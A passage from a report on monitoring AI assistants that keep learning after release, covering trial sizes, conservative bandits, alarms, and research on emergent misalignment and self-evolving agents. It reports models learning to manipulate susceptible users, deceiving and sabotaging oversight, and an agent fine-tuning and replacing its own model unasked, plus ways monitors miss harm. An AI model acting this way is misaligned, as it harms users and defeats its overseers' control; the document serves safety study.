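| 5 hours | 2,083 | 280 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 800 | 5% | 12 |
| 1 year | 3.65 million | 3,850 | 0.015% | 44 |
| 10 years | 36.5 million | 5,100 | 0.0015% | 57 |

A conventional trial with a 5% two-sided false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would test about 2,300 replies per version, regardless of how long the choice between versions matters. That is too many if the choice matters for a day and too few if it matters for a year.

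The table assumes that reviewers label every reply in the trial. If they can label only 100 a day while the assistant gives 10,000, then 99 other people are exposed for each labelled reply. Over a year, the best trial then has about 1,400 labels per version and takes 28 days, and the expected number of extra harmful replies rises from 44 to about 1,900. For an operator in this position, hiring more reviewers would help far more than improving the statistics.

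*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a related approach by Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov that doesn't need a value for $d$. They choose a trial size that limits the average loss from wrong picks, however large or small the true difference is. This takes far fewer patients than a conventional trial, because a wrong pick does little harm when the treatments are similar and is unlikely when they are very different. For example, if the better version's harm rate is 1% and the operator will accept an average loss of one extra harmful reply per thousand, about 700 labels per version are enough. A conventional trial designed to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1% would need about 160,000. For this assistant, though, one extra harmful reply per thousand adds up to 3,650 a year.

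### A service with no last user

For a service with no planned end, $N$ is the number of replies the choice between versions will affect, which may be far smaller than the number the service will ever give. If each update completely replaces the last, the choice matters only until the next update. With an update every five hours, even the best trial uses more than a quarter of the available replies and picks the worse version one time in six. If later versions inherit the fault, however, $N$ could cover months or years of replies.

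A rough estimate of $N$ is often enough. In this example, going from one year to ten raises the best trial size by only about a third. The best size is much more sensitive to $d$, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

The horizon also helps an operator decide whether an assistant should keep learning at all. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of cutting the assistant's harm rate from 1% to 0.9%, which would prevent 10 harmful replies a day. It also has a 10% chance of raising the rate to 2%, which would cause 100 extra harmful replies a day for 12 days, until an alarm sounds and the operator rolls the update back. On average, an update would cause 120 harmful replies and prevent one a day. If less harm is the only benefit, an update is worth releasing only if improvements last at least 120 days. A faster alarm would shorten this break-even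 time, but it grows as improvements become rarer, and eventually they don't last long enough to justify further learning.

If improvements last forever and the service never ends, this calculation makes the future benefit unlimited, so it can be used to justify almost any harm to today's users. Medical ethics doesn't allow this. Doctors owe their current patients proper care, and a trial can ethically assign treatments at random only while experts are uncertain which is better. Patients in a trial have also usually agreed to take part, but we can't assume a chatbot's users have. It seems reasonable to set a limit on present harm first, and to use the horizon model only to choose among options within that limit.

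### Regret, and a limit on losses

The patient-horizon model tests two options and then commits to one. Computer scientists study a more continuous version called the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Health apps such as Oralytics and MiWaves use bandit algorithms to decide when to send people prompts.

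The standard measure of the cost of learning is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option has average reward $\mu_*$ and the learner chooses option $x_t$ at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = T\mu_* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{x_t}$$

The expected loss $L(n)$ is the regret of a learner that tests each of two options $n$ times and then commits. With a good bandit algorithm, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero, but we can't tell from this how much harm the algorithm does at the start.

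*Conservative Bandits* (2016) therefore introduced a limit for companies that want to experiment without losing too much revenue. The learner has a familiar default option with average reward $\mu_0$. In the form that *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) uses, its total reward must at every step $t$ be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned:

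$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

The assistant's default would be a frozen copy with a known harm rate of 1%. If a harmless reply earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, $\mu_0$ is 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the assistant can give about 10 more harmful replies a day than the frozen copy.

Under the limit, the frozen copy builds up a surplus that can offset shortfalls from the new version. Each reply from the frozen copy is, on average, 0.00099 above the required minimum. If the new version's harm rate could be as high as 2%, its replies could average 0.00901 below the minimum, so it can give about one reply in ten. If the operator can't rule out that every reply from the new version would be harmful, it can give only one in a thousand. Its share can grow as evidence accumulates that it is safe.

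*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) points out that one such method is often too cautious, choosing the default for a very long time before it tries anything new. The paper suggests checking the limit only at fixed checkpoints, so that the learner has time to recover from a bad choice. That makes sense for revenue, which a company can earn back, but better results later don't undo an injury to a user.

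The savings account can also allow too much harm. After a year on the frozen copy, it would permit about 3,600 extra harmful replies. The limit alone would then let a new version with a 2% harm rate serve everyone for 40 days. A single e-process has a similar problem, because its alarm is slow after a long good record. An operator could avoid this buildup by starting a new account at each update.

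The learner also has to know how well the default performs. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats a company's current strategy as the default, and extends the method to cases where the learner has to estimate that strategy's reward. Because the company's data come only from what it already does, they may give a very good estimate of how the current strategy performs but little information about the alternatives.

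A stricter limit would require the learner never to do worse than the default in practice. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that this is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions also change the situations it meets later. For example, an assistant that gives someone bad financial advice may face different questions from that person a month later. The learner's actual rewards depend on these situations and on luck, so they can always fall below what the default would have earned on average. An operator can limit expected losses, or make large ones unlikely, but can't promise that users will never be worse off.

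### When a mistake can't be undone

Regret adds up losses, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. That is the wrong way to count if a single mistake can cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying essentially every possible behavior. They count differently. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it altogether is

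$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

A learner with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor to show it a safe action. They prove that in general the learner must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But they also prove that if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for an algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless, a learner that can ask for help can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic. Over time, the share of steps at which this learner needs help falls toward zero, and so does its extra risk compared with the mentor's.

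*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method. The learner acts on its own when a situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. For the assistant, this could mean passing unfamiliar medical questions to a doctor. Deciding what counts as familiar is difficult. Two questions about the same drug may look almost identical even though one comes from a pregnant woman, for whom the drug is dangerous. The method also needs a mentor who is available and knows the safe answer. The paper's theorems give a good reason not to let a system explore freely where mistakes are irreversible, but because of these requirements, they don't show that today's language models can learn safely this way.

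### Leaving some users on a frozen copy

The objections to adaptive trials don't all apply equally to AI. Doctors in a trial might steer patients toward the winning treatment, but nobody can do this with an AI system if software assigns the versions and no one knows which one a user has. Small group sizes are also less of a problem for a service that gives thousands of replies a day, although few of those replies may be labeled. Changes over time are an even greater danger for AI, because an assistant's users can start asking different questions overnight, whereas a clinical trial tries to enroll the same kind of patients throughout.

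Suppose the operator sends 10% of the assistant's traffic to a new version in the first week and, because it seems to be working well, 90% in the second. The rest goes to a frozen copy. Both versions are equally safe, with a harm rate of 1% in the first week and 2% in the second, when users ask harder questions. If the assistant gives 10,000 replies a week, each version gives 10,000 over the two weeks, but the new version gives 190 harmful replies and the frozen copy gives 110. The new version looks about 70% more harmful only because it handled most of the traffic in the week with harder questions.

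The remedy is to keep a fixed, randomly chosen share of users on a frozen copy and compare that copy with the learning version over the same period. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), a review that defends careful use of adaptive designs, notes that reserving a share of patients for the control group likewise makes a trial more resistant to changes over time.

Because both groups face the same changes in the world, the difference between their harm rates measures the effect of learning. The comparison can show that halting learning would be a mistake even though harm has risen. If the learning version's rate has risen from 1% to 2% while the frozen copy's has risen from 1% to 3%, learning is preventing harm. The operator may still need to restrict or withdraw both versions, since a 2% rate may be unacceptable whatever caused it.

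Trials should randomly assign each user to one version of the assistant, rather than assigning each reply separately. The assistant's earlier answers can affect what someone asks later, so data from a person who gets replies from both versions can't show what effect either would have had alone. Replies to the same user also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 labels from 20 people provide much less evidence than 1,000 labels from 1,000 people.

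Comparing two versions takes more labels than comparing one version with a known rate, because chance affects both measured rates. With a 5% false-alarm risk and a 10% miss risk, telling 2% from a known rate of 1% takes about 1,200 labels. Telling two versions apart at the same rates takes about 2,500 labels for each, or 50 days at 100 labels a day in total. That is far too slow for the main alarm, but the operator can store the frozen copy's replies and label them only when an alarm sounds on the learning version, ideally with extra reviewers who don't know which version wrote each reply. If 5% of users are on the frozen copy, it produces 500 replies a day, enough to reach 2,500 in five days.

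Keeping a group of users on the frozen copy also raises an ethical problem. If learning cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1%, the 5% of users on the frozen copy together receive about five extra harmful replies a day. Bartlett's team faced the same problem with ECMO, though usually much less is at stake for each user of an AI system. The operator could end the comparison once the benefit is clear and start another with a recent checkpoint as the frozen copy. But each new copy becomes the standard for judging later versions, so a decline too small to detect in any one comparison could continue through many of them. Occasionally testing the original copy on stored requests, without showing its answers to users, would help reveal such a decline.

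## Experiments on how continued training makes models harmful

Researchers have trained many models until they misbehaved, and found that harm can build up slowly, affect only some users or some kinds of request, or partly remain after training that seems to repair the model. These results are often more complicated than the calculations so far, which assumed that an update raises the assistant's harm rate from 1% to 2% all at once, that a random sample of replies shows the rise, and that a rollback undoes it.

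### Ordinary training that weakens refusals

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can make models less likely to refuse, even when the examples are harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone increased harmful responses by about 6.5% in models of the standard design.

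*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, contains the best record of how models become harmful over the course of continued training. They studied a method in which a language model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps during 200 steps of this training. The share of safe responses fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another system, which learned to use a computer by practicing on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

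An alarm takes longer to sound when the assistant gets worse gradually. Suppose its harm rate climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 days. A CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 2%, with a limit of $\ln 100{,}000$ and 100 labels a day, hardly moves until the rate passes 1.44%, which takes 44 days. The alarm sounds after about three months. By then users have received roughly 4,000 extra harmful replies, compared with about 2,900 if the rise is sudden.

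Average scores reveal weaker refusals only if someone keeps testing the model on harmful requests. Most users never make such requests, so a random sample of 100 replies a day may not include a reply to one.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code didn't show this effect. The measured rate depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked out for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

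Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that score well. Their grader gave wrong answers high scores, and the misbehavior grew as training continued. This result is especially relevant to a service that learns from its users, because a thumbs-up is also a score. If users tend to reward bad advice in one area, the model may start to misbehave in others.

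Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models got worse on the same test. Some of that is unsurprising, since the test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to what the medical data taught. Smaller models seem fairly resistant to insecure code, but they may still be unsafe to train on whatever users approve of.

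Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during training to see when the misbehavior began. For the first eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, the largest model behaved much like a copy trained on secure code. By then it had learned at least 93% of the task. Its alignment scores then fell sharply. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misbehavior and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. When models were trained on medical advice, the misbehavior began much earlier, and no checkpoint both avoided it and kept that much of the learning.

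An assistant that gave 10,000 replies a day and trained on all of them would get through 1,000 examples in less than three hours. If the deployed model were updated every five hours, all the harm could therefore reach users in a single update, even if it had developed over many training steps. But every example in this experiment was bad, and a realistic mixture of good and bad examples would probably take longer to make a model harmful.

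Some of the apparent suddenness may come from how researchers measure misalignment. Typically, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned, so a steady decline can look like a jump if many scores fall below 30 at about the same time. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also looked inside a 14-billion-parameter model for the sudden change that earlier researchers had reported at the point where misbehavior begins. They reproduced the misbehavior but found no internal change that consistently accompanied it.

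### Harm that standard tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a request resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers were when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

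The gap was larger when GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when told to write each answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

A system that learns from its users trains on its own recent conversations, so the next requests it gets are likely to resemble that data and bring out whatever it has learned, including harmful behavior. The operator can look for this behavior by sampling live conversations at random, because the sample will include such requests about as often as users make them. A fixed set of test questions may include none, but the operator knows what data went into each update and can write questions that resemble it.

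Whether a model appears harmful also depends on what is measured. In 15 of Schreiber and Goldstein's combinations of model and training run, the model became misaligned or less truthful, but it became both in only five. A model that Wang and colleagues trained, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, scored zero on their main test of misalignment but deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. An operator could do the same, though this would use up some of the error budget.

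### Learning from approval

People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, so a system that learns from approval can learn to flatter or manipulate. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to these tactics, the models learned to recognize and target those users while treating everyone else normally.

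An average harm rate can almost completely hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 2% of the assistant's users are susceptible, and learning raises the rate of harmful replies to them from 1% to 20%. The average over all users rises only to 1.38%, too little for an alarm designed around 2% to detect reliably. If reviewers could label replies to the susceptible users alone, the CUSUM with a limit of $\ln 100{,}000$ would raise an alarm after about 90 labels. But these users are hard to identify. An operator can track groups that are easy to define, such as new users or people who mention an illness, but a model might target users based on signs that nobody thought to track.

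Reviewers may also misjudge individual replies. Flattery often looks like kindness in a reply read on its own, and many users initially liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Learning from approval can also go wrong suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and their ratings. They tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds of conversation. Its behavior was stable for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. In between, it had given a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This shows that a single rewarded mistake can lead to a collapse, but one simulated run with ten test questions is little evidence of how often that happens.

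In a larger test, researchers gave seven leading models a written record of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, calm reassurance had always worked, so the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Across the 40 cases, the models put past success ahead of the interests of users or the business an average of 71.8% of the time, and none did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records to encourage this mistake, so the rate in normal use should be much lower.

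### Agents that edit themselves

Shao and colleagues call harmful change in self-improving agents "misevolution". They also studied two systems whose model weights did not change. One was a coding agent that summarized lessons from its own work over three rounds and then used them as advice. The other was a group of agents, where software adjusted how they worked together to improve coding results. The researchers then asked both systems for malicious code. They also tried a simple repair, instructing the coding agent to treat its memories only as a reference and the group to consider safety when combining answers.

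| System | Measure | Before | After self-editing | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Adjusted workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Adjusted workflow | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, but the combining step favored detailed answers. Working malware is more detailed than a refusal, so the step favored malware over refusals. A before-and-after test showed this clearly, but someone who read the new instructions before approving them would probably have missed it.

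Agents that collect tools are at risk too. When Shao and colleagues offered agents software projects containing hidden malicious code, the most cautious model rejected only about 7% of them. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%. The experiment measured carelessness at one moment, not a decline over time, but a bad tool stays in the collection and the agent can use it again. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists later work on problems that spread between agents and on libraries of saved skills that misdirect tasks.

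An agent may also retrain its own model without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security company Irregular, describes a system in which one open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. Researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers from the application and asked it to fix the problem. The agent had access to the model's weights and to training software. It fine-tuned the model and replaced the original with the new version, which changed both the application and future copies of the agent.

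Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and the tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. They proposed retraining more reliably than they completed it. In further tests, a retrained model reproduced sensitive information from its training data, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier.

An alarm that restarts its count at each update helps only if the operator knows an update has happened. The operator can easily detect a change of weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model in use with the one recorded for the last approved checkpoint, as long as the agent can't alter that record.

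### Whether internal signals come first

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that changes inside a model might be visible before its behavior gets worse. Researchers look for them in activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait such as harmlessness, they compare the average activations when prompts ask for the trait, $\bar h^+$, with those when prompts ask for its opposite, $\bar h^-$:

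$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}$$

If $\bar h_k$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ on a fixed set of neutral prompts, the model has moved along this direction $d$ by $(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d$ since training began. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers use such directions to predict and control the changes that narrow training causes. Directions that represent personality traits are called persona vectors.

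There is good evidence that internal features of this kind help cause the misbehavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal.

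The most encouraging evidence for an early warning comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained separate copies of GPT-4o on data containing different shares of bad answers. An internal feature they call the "toxic persona" became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was therefore a more sensitive signal than the test of behavior. But they compared different models after training, which doesn't show that the signal comes earlier as a single model is trained. The behavior may also have changed already in ways the test didn't cover, since Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code was enough to cause misbehavior on requests that resembled the training data.

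Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how early monitoring could detect misalignment. They tracked shifts in seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, a statistical model used these shifts to estimate the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%. Across 24 harmful training runs, the alarm came before the actual rate exceeded 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The average lead was a negligible 0.4 of a training step.

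It was accurate, however, when the new training resembled the runs used to calibrate it:

| What the monitor used | Harmful checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

An operator who watches only training loss, the usual measure of how well a model is learning its task, would miss nearly half of the harmful checkpoints. The 2% false-alarm rate for the seven traits came from five checkpoints, all in runs that later became harmful, so these alarms look more like early warnings than mistakes. With an update every five hours, a monitor that wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe versions would give more than one false alarm a day.

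Even if an internal check gives no earlier warning than behavior tests, it could be much faster than an alarm triggered by harmful replies, which takes days or weeks in the earlier examples. The check takes 115 prompts and no human reviewers, so an operator could run it on every update before users get the new version.

The greater problem is keeping the monitor accurate as the model changes. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a larger model without recalibrating, the monitor's most accurate version missed every harmful checkpoint. Recalibration reduced the share missed to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix that. This is a serious limitation for continual learning, because each update starts from the model that earlier updates produced. Recalibration also requires the operator to train copies of the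 model on harmful data and measure how they behave. A monitor calibrated with too few strongly harmful examples missed 68% of the harmful checkpoints.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. An operator might use these predictions to choose which questions to test most often.

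### Repairing the damage

Training on a few good examples can remove most of the visible misbehavior. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior remained above normal levels even after several times as much training.

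Rao and colleagues urge caution about such results. In their experiment, 40 good examples seemed enough to repair the model and make it resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and bad training could make the model misaligned again.

Repairing a misaligned model can also hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on ordinary questions, but the rate was still 0.41% when the request resembled the original coding data, compared with zero for a model that never had the bad training. That would be good enough for many uses, but an assistant that gives 10,000 replies a day could still give up to 41 misaligned ones if all its requests resembled that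 data.

Attempts to prevent the damage have also had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task by using a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less. Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the user wants the bad behavior, so that it doesn't learn to behave that way generally. Dubiński and colleagues found that this works well when users give no special instructions, but that instructions resembling the training prompt can bring the behavior back, even if they mean the opposite. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defense that keeps certain internal features from changing. It worked for one pass through the training data, but the misbehavior returned when training continued, so the defense may not last in a system that keeps learning.

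Developers can also adjust a model's activations while it answers, without retraining it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model toward honesty raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's. However, at least 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, so an operator who checked only honesty would have thought the model fully repaired when it was not.

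Given these results, rollback seems safer than repair. An earlier checkpoint has the weights from before the bad training, so no effects of that training can remain hidden, provided the operator also restores the memory, instructions and tools that went with the checkpoint. The operator still has to know which checkpoint is early enough. This may be obvious from the dates after a sudden collapse, but a slow decline has no clear beginning. If detecting a slow decline could take three months, the operator needs checkpoints older than that.

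## Tests of alarms on models that change while they run

Rollback helps only if an alarm sounds while the operator still has a good checkpoint. Several of the alarms tested on AI models build on one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which compares a model's average loss before and after release. A loss is a score for how bad one output is, such as 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

Before release, the operator measures the average loss on labeled examples and calculates an upper bound, $U_0$, that the true average probably doesn't exceed. After release, new labels feed a confidence sequence whose lower end, $L_t$, probably stays below the true average at every look. The alarm sounds when

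$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the increase in loss that the operator is willing to accept. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%.

The tolerance stops the alarm from sounding at harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to read handwritten digits, gave it altered images, and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in the model's error rate. Only shifting the digit's position consistently set off the alarm, though to a person this arguably looks like the least serious alteration.

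But the tolerance also makes the alarm slow. Suppose reviewers found 100 harmful replies among 10,000 before the assistant's release, which puts the upper bound on the original rate at about 1.2%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the rate since release passes 1.7%. If the true rate is 2% from the first day, that takes at least 15,000 labels on average, or five months at 100 a day. At a true rate of 3%, it could take as few as 900. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related alarm has a shorter expected delay when the increase in loss is larger. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an operator can instead set an absolute limit on the rate, which avoids the uncertainty about the original rate.

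### Following a sequence of models

Podkopaev and Ramdas assumed that the model stays fixed while the world around it changes. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, let the model change too. They studied image classifiers that adjust their own weights using each new batch of unlabeled images. One method for doing this, TENT, changes the weights so that the model becomes more certain of its answers. Such methods can keep a model useful when images get noisier, but they can also ruin it.

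If $p_k$ is the model in use at step $k$ and $R_k(p_k)$ is its expected loss on the data arriving then, the alarm tracks the running average

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k)$$

and compares it with the loss of the original model. The false-alarm guarantee survives because this kind of confidence sequence allows the expected loss to differ at every step.

That version still needs labels, which these classifiers don't get. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the model's own uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability it gives to its favorite answer. The monitor flags an image if this uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Some flagged answers are correct, so the monitor subtracts the share of answers that were both flagged and correct on the original data. For classification errors, the bound is then

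$$\bar R_t \ge \text{share flagged now} - \text{share flagged but correct originally}$$

For example, if the monitor originally flagged 5% of the images that the model got right, and it now flags 30% of all images, the model's error rate should be at least 25%. This holds if the monitor doesn't flag correct answers more often than before, or if it misses enough wrong answers to offset the increase.

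A fixed cutoff would soon stop working, because TENT raises the model's confidence whether or not its answers are right. So after each change, the monitor runs the new model on 1,000 labeled images from the original data and resets the cutoff to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this alarm with four adaptation methods. They accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm and a rise of five percentage points in the error rate.

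| Images | Error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | Stayed within the limit | Silent |
| The same kind of photographs with severe noise (ImageNet-C) | Exceeded the limit at once | Sounded in under 25 steps |
| School portraits from later years (Yearbook) | Exceeded the limit | Sounded |
| Satellite images from later years (FMoW) | Rose steadily but stayed within the limit | Silent |

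The researchers also deliberately ruined a model by running TENT with a very high learning rate until the model gave every image the same answer. The alarm sounded shortly afterward, even though it relied on the ruined model's own uncertainty. The new cutoffs probably explain this. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong about nearly all the stored images, so the best cutoff flags almost everything.

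The uncertainty signal failed for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into an answer. The two methods tested rescale this layer at every step, which at first left the model about equally uncertain about every image. The alarm then did not go off even under severe noise. Measuring how far an image's features were from those typical of the nearest class worked better. Operators who change how a system learns may therefore need to change its alarm too.

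These results are encouraging, but the alarms were fastest when the images were severely noisy from the first step. Image classifiers also output a probability for each possible answer, whereas a chatbot's uncertainty about its next word is a poor indicator of whether its advice will hurt someone.

### When labels are missing or late

An operator can train a separate model to predict a deployed model's errors, instead of relying on the deployed model's own uncertainty. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) found that such a predictor can be useful even if it is inaccurate. In their tests on tables of data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. But the alarm counts how often the predicted error exceeds a cutoff, so the predictor only had to separate most of the large errors from the small ones.

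They compared this with simply averaging the predicted errors. One test used artificial changes to four datasets. The other used US census data, with models trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and then applied to other states and years.

| Test | Alarm | Harmful changes detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial changes | Counts large predicted errors | 83% | 11% |
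| Artificial changes | Averages predicted errors | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Counts large predicted errors | 48% | 2% |
| Census | Averages predicted errors | 1% | 19% |

The better alarm still missed more than half of the harmful changes in the census data. Some of the missed changes may have been slight, since Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error as harmful. The guarantee also assumes that outputs that look bad but are fine don't become more common, and nobody can check this without labels. In one test with gradually increasing noise, Schirmer and colleagues found that this assumption failed for classification errors, while their weaker assumption held.

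A few human labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model, such as a language model acting as a judge, label most of the data. They then use a small human-labeled sample to correct the judge:

$$\hat R = \eta \times \text{judge's rate on the rest} + \text{human rate on the sample} - \eta \times \text{judge's rate on the sample}$$

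The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose that over ten days the assistant gives 100,000 replies and reviewers label a random 1,000 of them. The reviewers find 12 harmful replies (1.2%). The judge flags 16 of the same 1,000 (1.6%) and 1.5% of the other 99,000. With full weight on the judge, the corrected estimate is $1.5 + 1.2 - 1.6 = 1.1\%$.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the human sample measures the judge's bias. A better judge only makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the reviewers agree on ten harmful replies in the sample, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,500 human labels. Giving the judge's labels a weight of one half makes it as precise as one from 2,000, because the judge's false flags then add less noise. Zhang and colleagues adjust the weight as data arrive, but they set it before seeing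 the data it applies to, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee.

In some fields, labels arrive only after a long wait. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a "blind period". For example, a bank may not learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later. If labels take 30 days and a system updates every five hours, each label describes the output of a version that is about 144 updates old. An alarm can still use late labels, but the wait adds to the detection delay, and the operator has to record which version produced each output.

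Solozobov tested substitutes for labels on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the true labels. The substitutes combined signals such as changes in the transactions and in the model's scores. They detected every artificial change that altered the transactions but none that altered only which ones were fraudulent, because nothing they measured had changed. Fraudsters try to produce this second kind of change. The operator of a learning assistant is in a somewhat better position, since the replies change even if the requests don't, but someone still has to judge whether the new replies are harmful.

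### How a good record hides new harm

The running average in these alarms can hide a rise in harm for a long time. Suppose the assistant's harm rate is 1% for a year and then jumps to 2%. With a tolerance of half a point, the alarm should sound when the running average passes 1.5%, which takes another year. By then users have received 36,500 extra harmful replies. Labeling every reply perfectly would not help, because the true running average stays below the limit throughout that year.

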